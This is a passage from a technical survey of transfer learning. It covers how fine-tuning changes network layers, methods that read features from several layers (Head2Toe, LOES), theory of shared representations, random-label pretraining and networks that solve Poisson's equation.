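In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned the 12-layer version of BERT on three tasks and compared each layer before and after. Like CKA, their measure compares the pattern of similarities between examples, so it ignores changes that only rotate the representations. They also froze more and more of the bottom layers to find out how many could stay unchanged.

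For judging whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), only the top layers changed much, and accuracy held until freezing reached the last two layers. For finding the answer to a question in a passage (SQuAD), the representations stayed similar up to layer 7, and accuracy dropped once three or fewer layers could change. For labelling the grammatical structure of a sentence, changes began at layer 4 or 5, and accuracy fell with the fewest layers frozen.

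The result for grammar is surprising. Probes can read a lot of grammatical information from BERT without any fine-tuning, so one would expect from a probe sweep that this task needs the least retraining. Merchant and colleagues suggest that a model needs extra layers to assemble the tree structure of a sentence.

They also removed BERT's upper layers before fine-tuning. The first three layers alone came close to the full model on MNLI, and about the first five did on SQuAD. The early layers can therefore learn much of the task when the upper ones are missing, even though ordinary fine-tuning mainly changes layers near the output. The researchers note that those changes may partly reflect the larger gradients there.

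Fine-tuning mostly preserved what BERT had learned. Scores on probes for linguistic properties usually fell by 0.5 to 2 points, and representations changed much more for text like the fine-tuning data than for Wikipedia sentences. This fits the account of distorted features better than the results on animal photographs do. *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (Zhou and Srikumar, 2021) likewise found that fine-tuning keeps most of the spatial arrangement of the examples, and that it doesn't always improve performance.

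### Reading several layers at once

All these methods still give the head one layer to read. ELMo was an early alternative in language processing. For each word k, it provides a weighted sum of its layers, which *Deep Contextualized Word Embeddings in Transition-Based and Graph-Based Dependency Parsing* (2019) writes as

ELMo_k = γ Σⱼ sⱼ h_{j,k}

where h_{j,k} is the word's vector at layer j. The weights sⱼ are positive and add up to one, and γ sets the overall scale. Each target task learns its own values. *Deep contextualized word representations* (2018), which introduced ELMo, reports that coreference and question answering strongly favoured the first recurrent layer, while other tasks spread the weights more evenly. *Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings* (2018) found the largest weights below the top layer in every language model it compared.

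A weighted sum is cheap, but it gives all the features in a layer the same weight. *Head2Toe* lets the head choose individual features from every layer. Evci and colleagues justify this by approximating what fine-tuning does. If fine-tuning moves each weight w_ij by a small amount Δw_ij, then the new output is roughly

F(x; w*) ≈ F(x; w) + Σᵢ hᵢ cᵢ, with cᵢ = Σⱼ (∂F/∂zⱼ) Δw_ij

where hᵢ is a feature anywhere in the network and zⱼ is the input to a unit that reads it. If the coefficients cᵢ don't vary much between inputs, fine-tuning is close to fitting a linear head on all the features at once. The method has four steps:

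1. Pool the features at every layer, scale each layer's features to the same total size and join them into one long vector. For ResNet-50 this can have 1.7 million entries.
2. Train a linear head with a penalty that pushes all the weights of an unhelpful feature towards zero together.
3. Rank the features by the size of their weights and keep the top fraction, with cross-validation deciding how many.
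4. Train a new linear head on those features.

Head2Toe trains a head on features selected from across the network. On 19 image tasks with 1,000 training images each, a ResNet-50 averaged 57.0% accuracy with a head on the penultimate layer, 65.8% with Head2Toe and 63.6% with fine-tuning. The comparison used 24 settings per task for Head2Toe but only 4 for fine-tuning, which takes much more computation. Selecting individual features also worked better than selecting whole layers when the number of features was the same. The useful features were scattered over several depths, which is direct evidence against dividing the network at a single layer.

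Much of the gain from using another layer's features may come from combining two different descriptions of an image, wherever the second one comes from. In a simpler test, Evci and colleagues combined the penultimate layer with whichever other layer helped each task most, which improved the average by 3.5%. Combining it instead with the penultimate layer of a second ResNet-50 came within 1% of that.

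Frozen features also have limits that no choice of layers removes. On a task that required locating a small shape in a rendered image, Head2Toe scored 64.9% with the ResNet-50, while training a network from scratch scored 87.9% and fine-tuning scored 94.8%.

In *Beyond the Final Layer*, Ciernik, Morik and colleagues (2026) replaced fixed weights with a small attention module that mixes the layers of a frozen vision transformer. The module computes its weights from the representations, so the mix can differ between images. A companion paper, *Revealing Task-Dependent Layer Relevance via Attentive Multi-Layer Fusion*, used the learned weights to study where useful information is and found that the best depth depends strongly on the task.

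For large language models, a common alternative to full fine-tuning is LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small low-rank matrices that add to them. *Improving LLM Final Representations with Inter-Layer Geometry* (Ulanovski, Blyachman and Bechler-Speicher, 2026) describes a method that beat LoRA on most of the tasks tested while leaving the model frozen. The method averages the token vectors at each layer and passes these averages to a small network that exchanges information between layers. The comparison doesn't separate LoRA's effects by block, so it doesn't show which blocks most need adapters.

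Averaged over the paper's five classification tasks for Llama 3 8B, the gains over a linear head were very large, but most of them didn't come from the extra layers.

| What the head reads | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Last layer | 60.3 |
| Learned weighted sum of all layers | 57.6 |
| Best single layer | 64.9 |
| Last layer, through a small nonlinear network | 84.0 |
| All layers, through the layer-mixing network | 88.2 |

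A nonlinear head on the last layer gets about 85% of the improvement, so the remaining four points, rather than the full improvement, are the better estimate of what the other layers add. An ELMo-style weighted sum of layers never beat the best single layer in any of the 20 model-task combinations, although it includes every single layer as a special case. This suggests a training problem more than a limit of the method.

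### Choosing layers with LOES

Searching every combination of layers takes a lot of computation, and the layers with the best individual scores may all contain the same information. *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations* introduces LOES (Layer-wise Optimal Embedding Selection), which looks for layers that add new information. LOES uses 20% of the training examples. X_ℓ is the table of representations at layer ℓ, with one row per example, and Y marks each example's class with a 1.

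1. Fit a *ridge probe* at every layer. This is a linear regression with a penalty λ on large weights, and it has the direct solution W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY.
2. Pick the layer with the lowest score, which combines the probe's error with a penalty for features that vary mostly along a few directions.
3. Remove from every other layer the part that the chosen layers S already explain: X̃_ℓ = X_ℓ − X_S(X_SᵀX_S + εI)⁻¹X_SᵀX_ℓ, where ε is a small constant.
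4. Compute the remaining error, R = Y − Ŷ, where Ŷ is the prediction so far. Fit a ridge probe from each X̃_ℓ to R.
5. Pick the layer with the lowest score. The score now also includes a penalty for overlap with the chosen layers and, in classification, a reward for class means that lie far apart.
6. Fit a probe from the new layer's original features to Y, add its prediction to Ŷ, and return to step 3 until there are three or four layers.

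A normal linear classifier then trains on the chosen layers joined together.

Step 6 can make the predictions in Ŷ add up to more than Y, because each chosen layer's probe predicts the full labels. If two layers each recover 80% of Y, their predictions sum to 1.6Y and the "remaining error" is −0.6Y. A ridge probe fits a sign-flipped target as easily as the original, so the ranking may still hold, but from the third layer onwards R isn't strictly the remaining error.

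Using three layers from the small DINOv2 model instead of the last layer alone raised accuracy from 48.6% to 60.9% on car models and from 75.1% to 82.6% on bird species. Gains were small or absent when the target was close to the pretraining data. The accuracy of DeiT, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet's labels, fell from 98.6% to 98.4% on a subset of ImageNet.

In one speech model, LOES picked layers 0 to 3 for detecting faked speech and layers 5 to 8 for recognising emotion. Accuracy rose from 90.9% to 98.8% on the first task and from 37.8% to 69.1% on the second. Because the two ranges don't overlap, no single cut in that network would suit both tasks.

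It is less clear how much of the gain comes from choosing the layers well. The table shows results for ModernBERT, a 22-layer text encoder, on two tasks that involve classifying requests to a digital assistant.

| Layers used | Requests by domain (MTOP) | Requests by scenario |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Last layer | 78.1 | 62.8 |
| Four random layers | 93.9 | 77.5 |
| Four layers chosen by LOES | 94.5 | 78.5 |

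Randomly chosen layers give more than 90% of the improvement on both tasks. The choice of layers matters more for some image targets. On cars, the last three layers of the small DINOv2 reached 50.1%, against 60.1% for three layers chosen by LOES. Most of these comparisons use the last layer as the baseline, so the gains combine the benefit of a better depth with the benefit of reading several depths. Odonnat and colleagues found gains of up to 10 points from choosing one better place to probe. All the LOES classifiers trained for 15 epochs (passes through the data) with one learning rate, which may have left the last-layer baseline below its best performance.

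### How fine-tuning hides a poor cut

The LOES experiments include the small DINOv2 model, both frozen and fine-tuned, on the same seven image datasets. The table shows the accuracy from using the last layer and the points gained by using three chosen layers instead.

| Target | Frozen, last layer | Gain from three layers | Fine-tuned, last layer | Gain from three layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
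| Car models | 49.4 | +10.7 | 76.8 | +5.1 |
| Textures | 61.6 | +7.0 | 72.6 | +2.1 |
| Bird species | 76.3 | +6.8 | 79.2 | +2.9 |
| Scenes | 68.5 | +3.5 | 66.4 | +2.5 |
| Dog breeds | 81.3 | +2.7 | 80.5 | +0.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 83.4 | +0.8 | 90.8 | +0.2 |
| Subset of ImageNet | 93.7 | +0.5 | 93.7 | +0.3 |

Fine-tuning reduced the gain on every dataset, from 4.6 points to 2.0 on average. The late layers can learn to pass on the information that the head was missing, so a poor choice of cut matters less. The effect was more extreme in Kornblith and colleagues' comparison of losses, where fine-tuning removed almost all of the large differences between frozen features on car models. Similar scores after fine-tuning are therefore poor evidence that two cuts are equally good, or that the features were general before fine-tuning.

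Fine-tuning doesn't always make up for reading only the last layer. On birds, scenes and dogs, combining three frozen layers was 3.5 to 5.6 points more accurate than fine-tuning the network and reading only its last layer. All of these scores come from test images similar to the training images, and Kumar and colleagues found that fine-tuning works best on such images. The frozen layers might have a larger advantage on less familiar images.

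## Theory of shared features, and the test with random labels

Researchers have measured where a trained network's features stop being useful for other tasks. Theorists usually start by assuming that several tasks share some function of the input, then work out how much data it takes to find and reuse that function.

### Source data for the features, target data for the head

In the standard model, each task t has its own simple head f_t, and all the tasks share one representation h:

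y = f_t(h(x)) + noise

The learner first fits h together with a head for each of T source tasks, using n examples per task. It then freezes h and fits a new head on m examples of the target task. This is the usual method of training a new head on a frozen backbone, except that the source network learns many tasks at once.

The simplest case is fully linear, and Du, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, worked out its cost. The input has d numbers, h(x) = Bᵀx reduces them to r features, and each head is a weighted sum of those features. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the error on the target task beyond the unavoidable noise is at most

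σ² (dr / nT + r / m)

where σ² is the variance of the noise. Fitting a linear regression to the target data alone gives σ² d / m.

Both terms match a rule of thumb for least squares, that the error is the noise variance times the number of weights divided by the number of examples. The matrix B has dr weights, which are fitted using all nT source examples, while the new head has r weights, which are fitted using only the m target examples.

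Suppose there are 1,000 inputs and 10 shared features, with 50 source tasks of 10,000 examples each and 200 target examples.

| What the learner fits | Weights | Examples | Error, in units of σ² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Representation, on source data | 10,000 | 500,000 | 0.02 |
| New head, on target data | 10 | 200 | 0.05 |

The total is 0.07. A regression on the target data alone would need about 14,300 examples to do as well, and with 200 it has fewer examples than weights. These figures are rough because they omit a constant and a logarithm (about 9 here) that multiply the source term in the full theorem. The theorem also requires n well above d, m well above r, and at least 2r source tasks.

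Earlier theorists assumed that tasks are random draws from a larger population. Under that assumption alone, the bound on the error from learning h shrinks only as the number of tasks grows, and more examples per task don't help. But people usually have few source tasks with many examples each, so the older bounds didn't explain why transfer works so well in practice. Du and colleagues instead required the source tasks to cover whatever the target task needs. Their result also applies to a single source task with many classes, with each class treated as a task, which is closer to how people use ImageNet.

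Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, extended the result to general losses and to heads that needn't be linear. If C(H) measures the complexity of the possible representations and C(F) that of the possible heads (roughly, how many parameters each has), the error is at most about

(1/ν) √((C(H) + T·C(F)) / nT) + √(C(F) / m)

where ν measures how diverse the source tasks are. Learning the target task alone gives about √((C(H) + C(F)) / m), which is much larger when the representation is complex and target data are scarce. The square roots make this a weaker guarantee than the linear one, but it covers classification and deep networks with linear heads.

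In later theory, too, target data are needed only to fit the head. *Provable Meta-Learning of Linear Representations* (2020) proves both upper and lower bounds for the linear case. *On The Concurrence of Layer-wise Preconditioning Methods and Provable Feature Learning* (2025) bounds the target error by two terms, one proportional to the squared distance between the learned features and the true ones, and the other the error from fitting the head. Only the second term shrinks with more target data. *Knowledge Transfer for Conditional Flow Matching* (2026) proves a similar result for models that generate data by gradually transforming noise, where the head fitted to the target data is small.

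### Task diversity

If the source heads in the same example lack diversity, so that none of the 50 gives any weight to the tenth feature, the source labels do not depend on that feature. The learner can still recover the other nine directions, but the tenth column of B only fits noise, because every choice of it predicts the source labels equally well.

Now suppose the target head weights all ten features equally, so each accounts for a tenth of the signal. If the signal has variance 1 and the features are uncorrelated, a frozen backbone leaves an error of about 0.1, however many source or target examples there are. With σ² = 1, that alone is more than the total error of 0.07 in the diverse case.

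More often, the source tasks will use a feature a little. For linear heads, the T source heads form the rows of a matrix A, and the smallest eigenvalue of AᵀA/T measures how much the source tasks use the feature (or mixture of features) they use least. If heads of length 1 spread their weight evenly over ten features, this eigenvalue is 0.1. If the average squared weight on one feature is only 0.001, the eigenvalue is about 0.001, and the source term in Tripuraneni and colleagues' bound for linear classifiers is a hundred times larger.

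Their general definition compares two errors for any learned representation h′. The first is how much worse h′ does than the true h, averaged over the source tasks, when each task gets its best possible head. The second is the same gap on the worst target task in some class of interest. The source tasks are (ν, ε)-diverse if, for every h′,

worst target gap ≤ (average source gap) / ν + ε

Low error on the source tasks then guarantees low error on every target task in the class. The class can be narrow. In one example, h(x) is a single weighted sum of the inputs, every head is a rising curve, and the guarantee covers only target curves close to a weighted average of the source curves.

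The source inputs must be diverse too. Du and colleagues require them to vary at least c times as much as the target inputs in every direction, and the source term in their error bound is proportional to 1/c. If the inputs vary along some direction only in the target data, the source tasks give no information about how to use that direction.

Diversity might explain why adding classes weakened tunnels much more than adding images per class in Harun and colleagues' experiments. Under neural collapse, a network trained on more classes uses more directions near its output. But the theorems match these experiments only loosely, because they assume that a shared h exists and that the learner finds the best possible fit, and neither is certain for a real network trained by gradient descent.

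### When transfer does harm

*Features are fate* (Tahir, Ganguli and Rotskoff, 2024) compares training from scratch with transfer from a single source task, the least diverse case. The network multiplies the input x by several weight matrices with no nonlinearity in between. The source and target answers are β_s · x and β_t · x, where β_s and β_t are unit vectors at an angle θ to each other. The d coordinates of x are independent and normally distributed with equal variance.

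After training on unlimited source data from very small initial weights, every penultimate feature is a multiple of β_s · x. The network has kept the one direction that its task needed and dropped the rest. A new head on these frozen features can only rescale that direction, so the error with m target examples is

sin²θ + (σ² + sin²θ) / (m − 2)

The first term is the part of β_t outside the frozen features, and no amount of target data reduces it. The table applies their formulas to 500 inputs and σ = 0.2, the values in one of their simulations. A network that always predicts zero has an error of 1.

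| Target examples | From scratch | Frozen, θ = 30° | Fine-tuned, θ = 30° | Frozen, θ = 70° | Fine-tuned, θ = 70° |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 1.06 |
| 250 | 0.54 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.88 | 0.04 |

If the tasks are similar, frozen features help a lot with little target data but hurt with plenty. In the noiseless case with fewer examples than input dimensions, freezing hurts when m/d, the share of input directions that the target data cover, exceeds cos²θ, the share of the target function that the source direction captures.

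When the network is fine-tuned instead, and there are fewer examples than inputs, the target data do not determine the weights in every direction. Gradient descent leaves the weights in the undetermined directions at their starting values, which come from β_s for the pretrained network and are about zero for the one trained from scratch. Pretraining therefore helps when β_s is closer to β_t than zero is, that is, when cos θ > 1/2 (an angle below 60°). With more examples than inputs, the data determine the weights in every direction, so the starting point no longer matters. This also fits the finding that fine-tuning hides the effect of a poor cut when there are enough target data.

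Comparing transfer with training from scratch is misleading near the point where the number of training examples equals the number of input dimensions. At that point the from-scratch error in this model is infinite, so transfer appears to help even when the two tasks have nothing in common. In simulations, this apparent benefit disappears when the from-scratch network is trained with a penalty on large weights. Penalizing the weights of the new head doesn't fix harmful transfer, because the penalty also shrinks the one useful direction.

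Roughly the same results held in two-layer nonlinear networks. Tahir and colleagues built the target task from 100 hidden units and the source task from a random subset of them, to control how many target features the source task lacked. The error floor rose with the number of missing features, and their estimate of where transfer starts to hurt became more accurate as the target dataset grew. Sharpening the features less aggressively during pretraining removed the harm altogether. Two standard measures of the distance between the source and target datasets did not predict whether transfer would help.

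These networks are too simple to show anything about depth. A chain of matrices can represent the same functions regardless of its length, as Tahir and colleagues acknowledge, and their nonlinear networks have only one hidden layer.

### Why the bounds don't choose a cut

All these bounds take the division between h and the heads as given. There are two reasons why they can't supply it.

One is that the same prediction can come from many pairs of backbone and head. Let A be any invertible function on the representation. Then

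g(h(x)) = g(A⁻¹(A(h(x))))

so A followed by g does not change anything as long as the head first undoes A. For example, suppose h outputs two numbers (a, b) and the head computes 3a + b. A different backbone could output (p, q) = (a + b, a − b), with a head that computes 2p + q. This is the same function, and no data could favour one description over the other. If the heads must be linear, A must be linear too, and the source tasks determine h only up to such a mixing. With more flexible heads, even a nonlinear layer can move from h to g, provided it is invertible.

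The other reason is depth. Suppose many tasks share the first five layers of a six-layer fully connected network with 500 units per layer and one output per task. Then they also share the first four, since the fifth layer can count as part of every head. Both descriptions satisfy the model, but a head on layer 5 has 500 weights and a head on layer 4 has 250,500. This makes the target term in Tripuraneni and colleagues' bound about 22 times larger for the head on layer 4, if complexity is the number of weights. The bound therefore favours cutting the network after the last layer the tasks share, but it gives no way to find that layer. The architecture of a fully connected network doesn't help either, because all its layers have the same form.

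The same layer number may correspond to different stages of the computation in two networks that compute the same function. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) compares trained transformers with a hand-built network that carries out belief propagation, an algorithm that infers hidden causes by passing messages step by step. The algorithm takes seven steps, and most of the transformers had eight layers. Transformers of other depths spread the same computation over all their layers, as long as they had enough for the task. Tenney and colleagues saw similar stretching between the 12-layer and 24-layer versions of BERT, but in Masarczyk and colleagues' classifiers extra layers only lengthened the tunnel. So a cut found at layer 7 of one network could belong at layer 7 of a deeper network or at the same relative depth, depending on the kind of network.

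### Theory about which layer to use

Some theory does compare layers, but it helps show whether to take features from an earlier or later layer more than which exact layer to use. *Investigating the Benefits of Projection Head for Representation Learning* (2024) proves that the lower layers of a linear network weight features more equally than the last layers do, and that the lower layers of a nonlinear network can hold more features. The last layers weight features by their importance to the source task. Taking features from an earlier layer therefore helps most when the target task needs a feature that is weak in the source data or that the augmentation distorts. The paper also finds that a fixed head that only reweights features can do about as well as a trained projection head, which suggests that much of the projection head's benefit comes from this uneven weighting.

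*Understanding Deep Representation Learning via Layerwise Feature Compression and Discrimination* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion from a theory in which features become more compressed at each layer. To test it, the researchers put one to five extra layers between a ResNet-18 and its classifier during pretraining, then discarded them. With more extra layers, the ResNet-18's output was less compressed and transferred better.

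*Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks* (2025) analyses networks so wide that their behaviour stops depending on the random initial weights. It describes each layer by the similarities between inputs at that depth, and follows how these change during training on the source task and then the target task. A theory of the cut would need this kind of account, although the analysis turns to simpler settings to get definite answers.

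The methods that do pick a layer use measurements. *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations* proves that one term in the LOES score minimises the worst-case error in estimating the head's weights. This term favours layers whose features vary equally in all directions, but it does not depend on the target task, so LOES also needs labels to identify the relevant layers. *IRIS* instead computes a score from the frozen backbone before any fine-tuning. Across six vision backbones, this score almost exactly predicted the best depth to unfreeze from and beat nine other candidates. The result is useful, but no theorem supports it.

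### Training on random labels

In the shared-feature model, useful features exist because the source tasks depend on them. A strict test of this idea is to give each training image a random label. The labels then contain no information about the images, so the network can only succeed by memorising them. Anything that transfers must come from the images themselves.

Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) ran this test in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* In the main experiment, they trained VGG-16, without its two large fully connected layers, on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images with random labels. They then replaced the output layer and fine-tuned the network on 25,000 different CIFAR-10 images, with either real labels or new random ones. They used no augmentation, because training on several altered copies of an image with the same label gives the network information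 about which changes to ignore. They also scaled each layer's weights back to their original size before fine-tuning, because Raghu and colleagues had found that the scale of pretrained weights can by itself speed up training.

In the first setting, with five random classes, the pretrained network learned faster than a network trained from scratch, on both real and random labels. In the second, with 50 random classes and different initial weights, it learned more slowly. In both settings, it reached lower final test accuracy on real labels than the network trained from scratch. So the benefit was faster learning, and only in the first setting, which is weaker than what Yosinski and colleagues meant by general features.

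#### The symmetry argument

They explain the benefit by the *principal components* of the data, the perpendicular directions along which the inputs vary most, second most, and so on. They prove that if the inputs to the first layer are normally distributed around zero, and the initial weights favour no direction, then training on random labels gives weights with the same principal components as the data. The proof uses symmetry and goes in four steps:

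1. The first layer uses an input x only through products w · x with its weight vectors. Rotating or reflecting every input and every weight vector together leaves these products unchanged, so everything later in the network stays the same.
2. Some of these rotations and reflections also leave the distribution of the inputs unchanged. The initial weights have no preferred direction and the labels are independent of the inputs, so the whole starting situation is equally likely before and after.
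3. A step of gradient descent on the rotated problem is the rotated version of the original step. The distribution of the weights therefore keeps the symmetry throughout training.
4. The only weight covariances with this symmetry are those whose principal components match the data's.

For instance, suppose the inputs are two independent numbers with variances 4 and 1. Flipping the sign of the second number doesn't change the distribution of the data, so it can't change the distribution of the trained weights either. The covariance between the two weights must then equal its own negative, so it is zero. The weights therefore have the same principal components as the data.

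The argument doesn't depend on the number of classes, the loss or the rest of the architecture, but it requires an optimiser that treats all directions alike. Maennel and colleagues include Adam, the usual optimiser for transformers, among the optimisers it covers. But Adam rescales each coordinate separately, so the proof as written shouldn't apply to it.

The proof also doesn't determine how much the weights vary along each component. In the experiments, the variance of the weights rose with the variance of the data, then fell for the components where the data varied most. The first layer also aligned with the data in real photographs, whether the labels were random or real. The paper attributes the result for real labels to the small size of the filters, since a patch of 3 × 3 pixels reveals almost nothing about the class of the whole image.

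#### Does alignment cause the speed-up?

To check, Maennel and colleagues replaced a small network's pretrained filters with random ones drawn with the same covariance. The network trained as fast as it had with the pretrained filters, within measurement error, so its training speed depended on the filters' overall statistics rather than on the individual filters.

They then built filters without pretraining, taking each convolutional layer in turn, by computing the principal components of the layer's inputs and assuming a certain amount of variation along each component. The table shows accuracy on real CIFAR-10 labels for a small network with three convolutional layers.

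| Layers built this way | Training accuracy, 100 steps | Test accuracy, 100 steps | Training accuracy, 1,000 steps | Test accuracy, 1,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 31% | 31% | 58% | 53% |
| First | 34% | 33% | 61% | 55% |
| First two | 38% | 37% | 67% | 56% |
| All three | 41% | 40% | 68% | 56% |

Doing this for all three layers worked as well as copying them from a network trained on random labels. The early test gain of 9 points shrank to 3 after 1,000 steps, as one would expect if the effect is mostly on training speed.

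#### How late layers hide the gain

In the network that trained more slowly, many units in the later layers became inactive as soon as the new task began, and many never recovered. Many of the network's units use ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, and a unit that outputs zero for nearly every image contributes almost nothing and barely trains. Early layers were affected much less. Making the network wider reduced the problem because enough working units remained.

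So even with meaningless labels, the early layers acquired something reusable while the late layers became specialised. Across more than 3,000 trained networks, random-label pretraining often sped up training on CIFAR-10. On the smaller of two ImageNet set-ups, however, it helped only ResNet-18. That was the only architecture whose weights Maennel and colleagues hadn't rescaled, so the gain may come from the scale of its weights. They also never moved a network from one dataset to another, so the copied layers always received images with the same principal components, which makes this an easy test of transfer.

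### Random labels with augmentation

Anagnostidis, Bachmann and colleagues (2022), in *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization*, used the data augmentation that Maennel and colleagues had left out. They gave each image one random label, shared by all its cropped, flipped or recoloured copies, and also blended pairs of images and their labels. Their networks had a convolutional backbone, such as ResNet-18, followed by a small fully connected projector that output the labels.

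They tested the backbone by classifying each test image according to the real labels of the 20 training images whose representations were closest to its own. The table gives this accuracy for ResNet-18.

| How the backbone trained | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not at all (random weights) | 40.6 | 16.6 | 4.6 |
| Random labels | 12.4 | 5.0 | 2.4 |
| Random labels, augmentation | 76.2 | 42.7 | 33.4 |
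| Real labels | 83.6 | 50.5 | 38.3 |
| Real labels, augmentation | 91.3 | 68.2 | 46.6 |

Without augmentation, memorising random labels made the backbone much worse than an untrained one, and the damage increased with depth. Accuracy measured after the first of ResNet-18's four stages fell only from 36.9% to 34.3%, but accuracy measured after the fourth fell from 36.2% to 14.9%. With augmentation, the network still fitted every random label, yet its backbone was nearly as good as one trained on real labels without augmentation.

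To find where the memorising happened, they classified the images at each depth twice, once by the real labels and once by the random ones. Throughout the backbone, accuracy on the real labels was better than in an untrained network, and accuracy on the random labels was at chance. In the projector, this pattern reversed. The boundary between general and specific layers is one of the sharpest in any of these experiments, and it falls exactly where the architecture changes from backbone to projector.

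They explain this by the network's limited capacity. A network can memorise 50,000 images, but augmentation produces a new version of each image at every step, far more than it can memorise one by one. It can fit the labels only by treating all the copies of an image alike, and features that are unaffected by cropping and colour are also good for recognising objects. In support, they gave every copy its own random label and found that fitting the labels became infeasible as the number of copies grew. When copies of an image shared a label, the backbone improved as the number of copies increased.

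Another experiment shows that augmentation helps with random labels only if the copies resemble one another, and that belonging to the same real class is not enough. It replaced the altered copies of each of 1,000 images with 50 different images of the same class. With real labels, this was better than ordinary augmentation (82.7% against 69.7%), but with random labels it was useless (12.4% against 54.7%), because unrelated photographs of cats have no simple connection that the network could use to group them.

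This links random labels to contrastive learning, where the network also learns from the fact that two pictures are copies of one image. It also shows how much information the choice of augmentation adds, because whoever chooses it has to know that a cropped or recoloured cat is still a cat.

### Inputs with no preferred directions

The symmetry argument predicts that when inputs vary equally in every direction, training on random labels teaches the first layer no directions that another task could use. If the inputs are independent, normally distributed numbers with the same variance, rotating them leaves their distribution unchanged, so rotation must also leave the distribution of the trained weights unchanged. The weights then have the same variance in every direction, as they did before training. Training can change their size, but rescaling removes that change. Maennel and colleagues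 did not test this prediction, since the variances in their synthetic data ranged from 0.1 to 3.0.

Such inputs can still support transfer if the tasks have something in common. Tahir and colleagues used this kind of input and found that transfer helped when the source and target answers depended on similar directions. Reusable layers can therefore come from structure in the inputs, which a network can learn even from random labels, or from structure shared by the outputs of several tasks. When both are missing, there is no theoretical reason to expect the early layers to be general.

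The prediction is exact only for normally distributed inputs. Photographs processed so that all their principal components have equal variance still contain edges, which a network could learn. A table of unrelated measurements, each scaled to the same variance, has less structure for a network to learn.

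## Data with little structure: tables, physical equations and molecules

Photographs and text usually provide both structured inputs and tasks that depend on the same features, the two sources of reusable layers. Tables of measurements and physical equations may provide only one or neither, and they also make it harder in other ways to choose where to cut the network.

A network's architecture often doesn't show where to look for transferable features. In VGG-16, the change from convolutional to fully connected layers is a sensible place to start. But the basic network for a table is a *multilayer perceptron* (MLP), a stack of fully connected layers, and nothing in its design distinguishes layer 2 from layer 3.

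The inputs of two tables may not match either. Neighbouring pixels tend to be similar in any photograph, so an edge detector learned from one collection works on another. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Learning for Tabular Data*, point out that the order of a table's columns has no meaning, and that two tables usually differ in both their columns and their labels. Column 3 might hold blood pressure in one table and a postcode in another. The first layer's weights for column 3 are then useless in the second table, so the first layer, which transfers best between photographs, may not transfer between tables at all.

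Many problems involving tables, physical equations or molecules have a single output, such as a price or an energy. Image classifiers trained on fewer classes use fewer directions near the output, and in the one-output linear networks that Tahir and colleagues analysed, only one direction remained.

Of these difficulties, the mismatch between columns has the most evidence. Fully connected networks can have a clear boundary, and networks with one output can keep many features.

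### Networks that solve equations

Magill, Qureshi and de Haan (2018), in *Neural Networks Trained to Solve Differential Equations Learn General Representations*, applied the layer-copying protocol of Yosinski and colleagues to networks that have no images to process. Their networks solve Poisson's equation on a square:

∇²u(x, y) = s(x, y) inside the square, and u = 0 on its edges

u is the electric potential that a small patch of charge creates when the edges are grounded, and s describes the patch. The network takes the coordinates x and y, passes them through four fully connected hidden layers of equal width, and outputs u. It needs no labelled examples, because the loss measures how badly the output violates the equation at random points in the square and on its edges. Moving the charge sideways creates a new task. The inputs mean the same thing in every task, so this experiment tests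 the effects of a uniform architecture and a single output without mismatched columns.

They trained networks with the charge at the centre, copied and froze the first n layers, and trained the remaining layers with the charge moved 0.6 of the way to the edge. As a control, they did the same without moving the charge. The table gives the loss after transfer divided by the control's loss, for networks 8 to 24 units wide.

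| Frozen layers | Loss ratio |
| --- | --- |
| First | About 5 |
| First two | About 5 |
| First three | 64 at width 8, falling to 18 at width 16 |
| All four | About 100,000 |

Magill and colleagues count the first two layers as general, because a ratio of 5 is within the variation between runs. Part of that ratio may also come from the control solving a different problem, with the charge in the middle. The fourth layer is clearly specific. Copying all four layers leaves only the output layer to train, so the new solution has to be a weighted sum of features learned for a charge in a different position. The ratios look very large next to the accuracy losses on ImageNet, partly because this loss is a squared error that can fall almost to zero. A ratio of 100,000 in squared error is a ratio of about 300 in the error itself.

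A stack of identical layers can have a boundary between general and specific features, but its position depends on width. The third layer became more general as the network widened, even though the task and depth stayed the same.

The protocol took hundreds of extra hours of computation for one pair of charge positions, so Magill and colleagues also developed a cheaper test. They reasoned that if a layer is general, networks trained on different tasks should learn similar versions of it. To compare two layers they used *singular vector canonical correlation analysis* (SVCCA), which finds the directions in one layer that correlate best with directions in the other. Most of the correlations were close to 0 or 1, so their sum, ρ, roughly counts the directions that the two layers share. Comparing networks whose charges are a distance Δ apart gives

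specificity = average over Δ of |ρ(0) − ρ(Δ)| / ρ(0)

where ρ(0) compares networks that solve the same task from different random weights. This took about 15 minutes for all their networks, and it agreed with the protocol about which layers were general. It is much less sensitive, though. At width 8, a specificity of 5% in the third layer corresponded to a loss ratio of 64, so a small difference in similarity can hide a large loss.

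SVCCA also showed that the first layer of wide networks used nine directions. Two were rotated versions of the x and y coordinates, and the others picked out the corners, walls and centre of the square. These features are useful wherever the charge is, because every task has the same square with the same grounded edges. The input is just a pair of coordinates, so the features' generality comes from what the tasks share.

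Although the network outputs only one number per point, its late layers did not collapse. In the widest networks, the number of directions in use rose almost linearly with depth, up to the last hidden layer. The network has to get the whole surface right, and the output layer builds that surface by adding up many features. The fourth layer therefore used the most directions but was also the most specific, so choosing a layer by a measure like effective rank would have picked the wrong one as the best source of features.

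### Inputs that are random numbers

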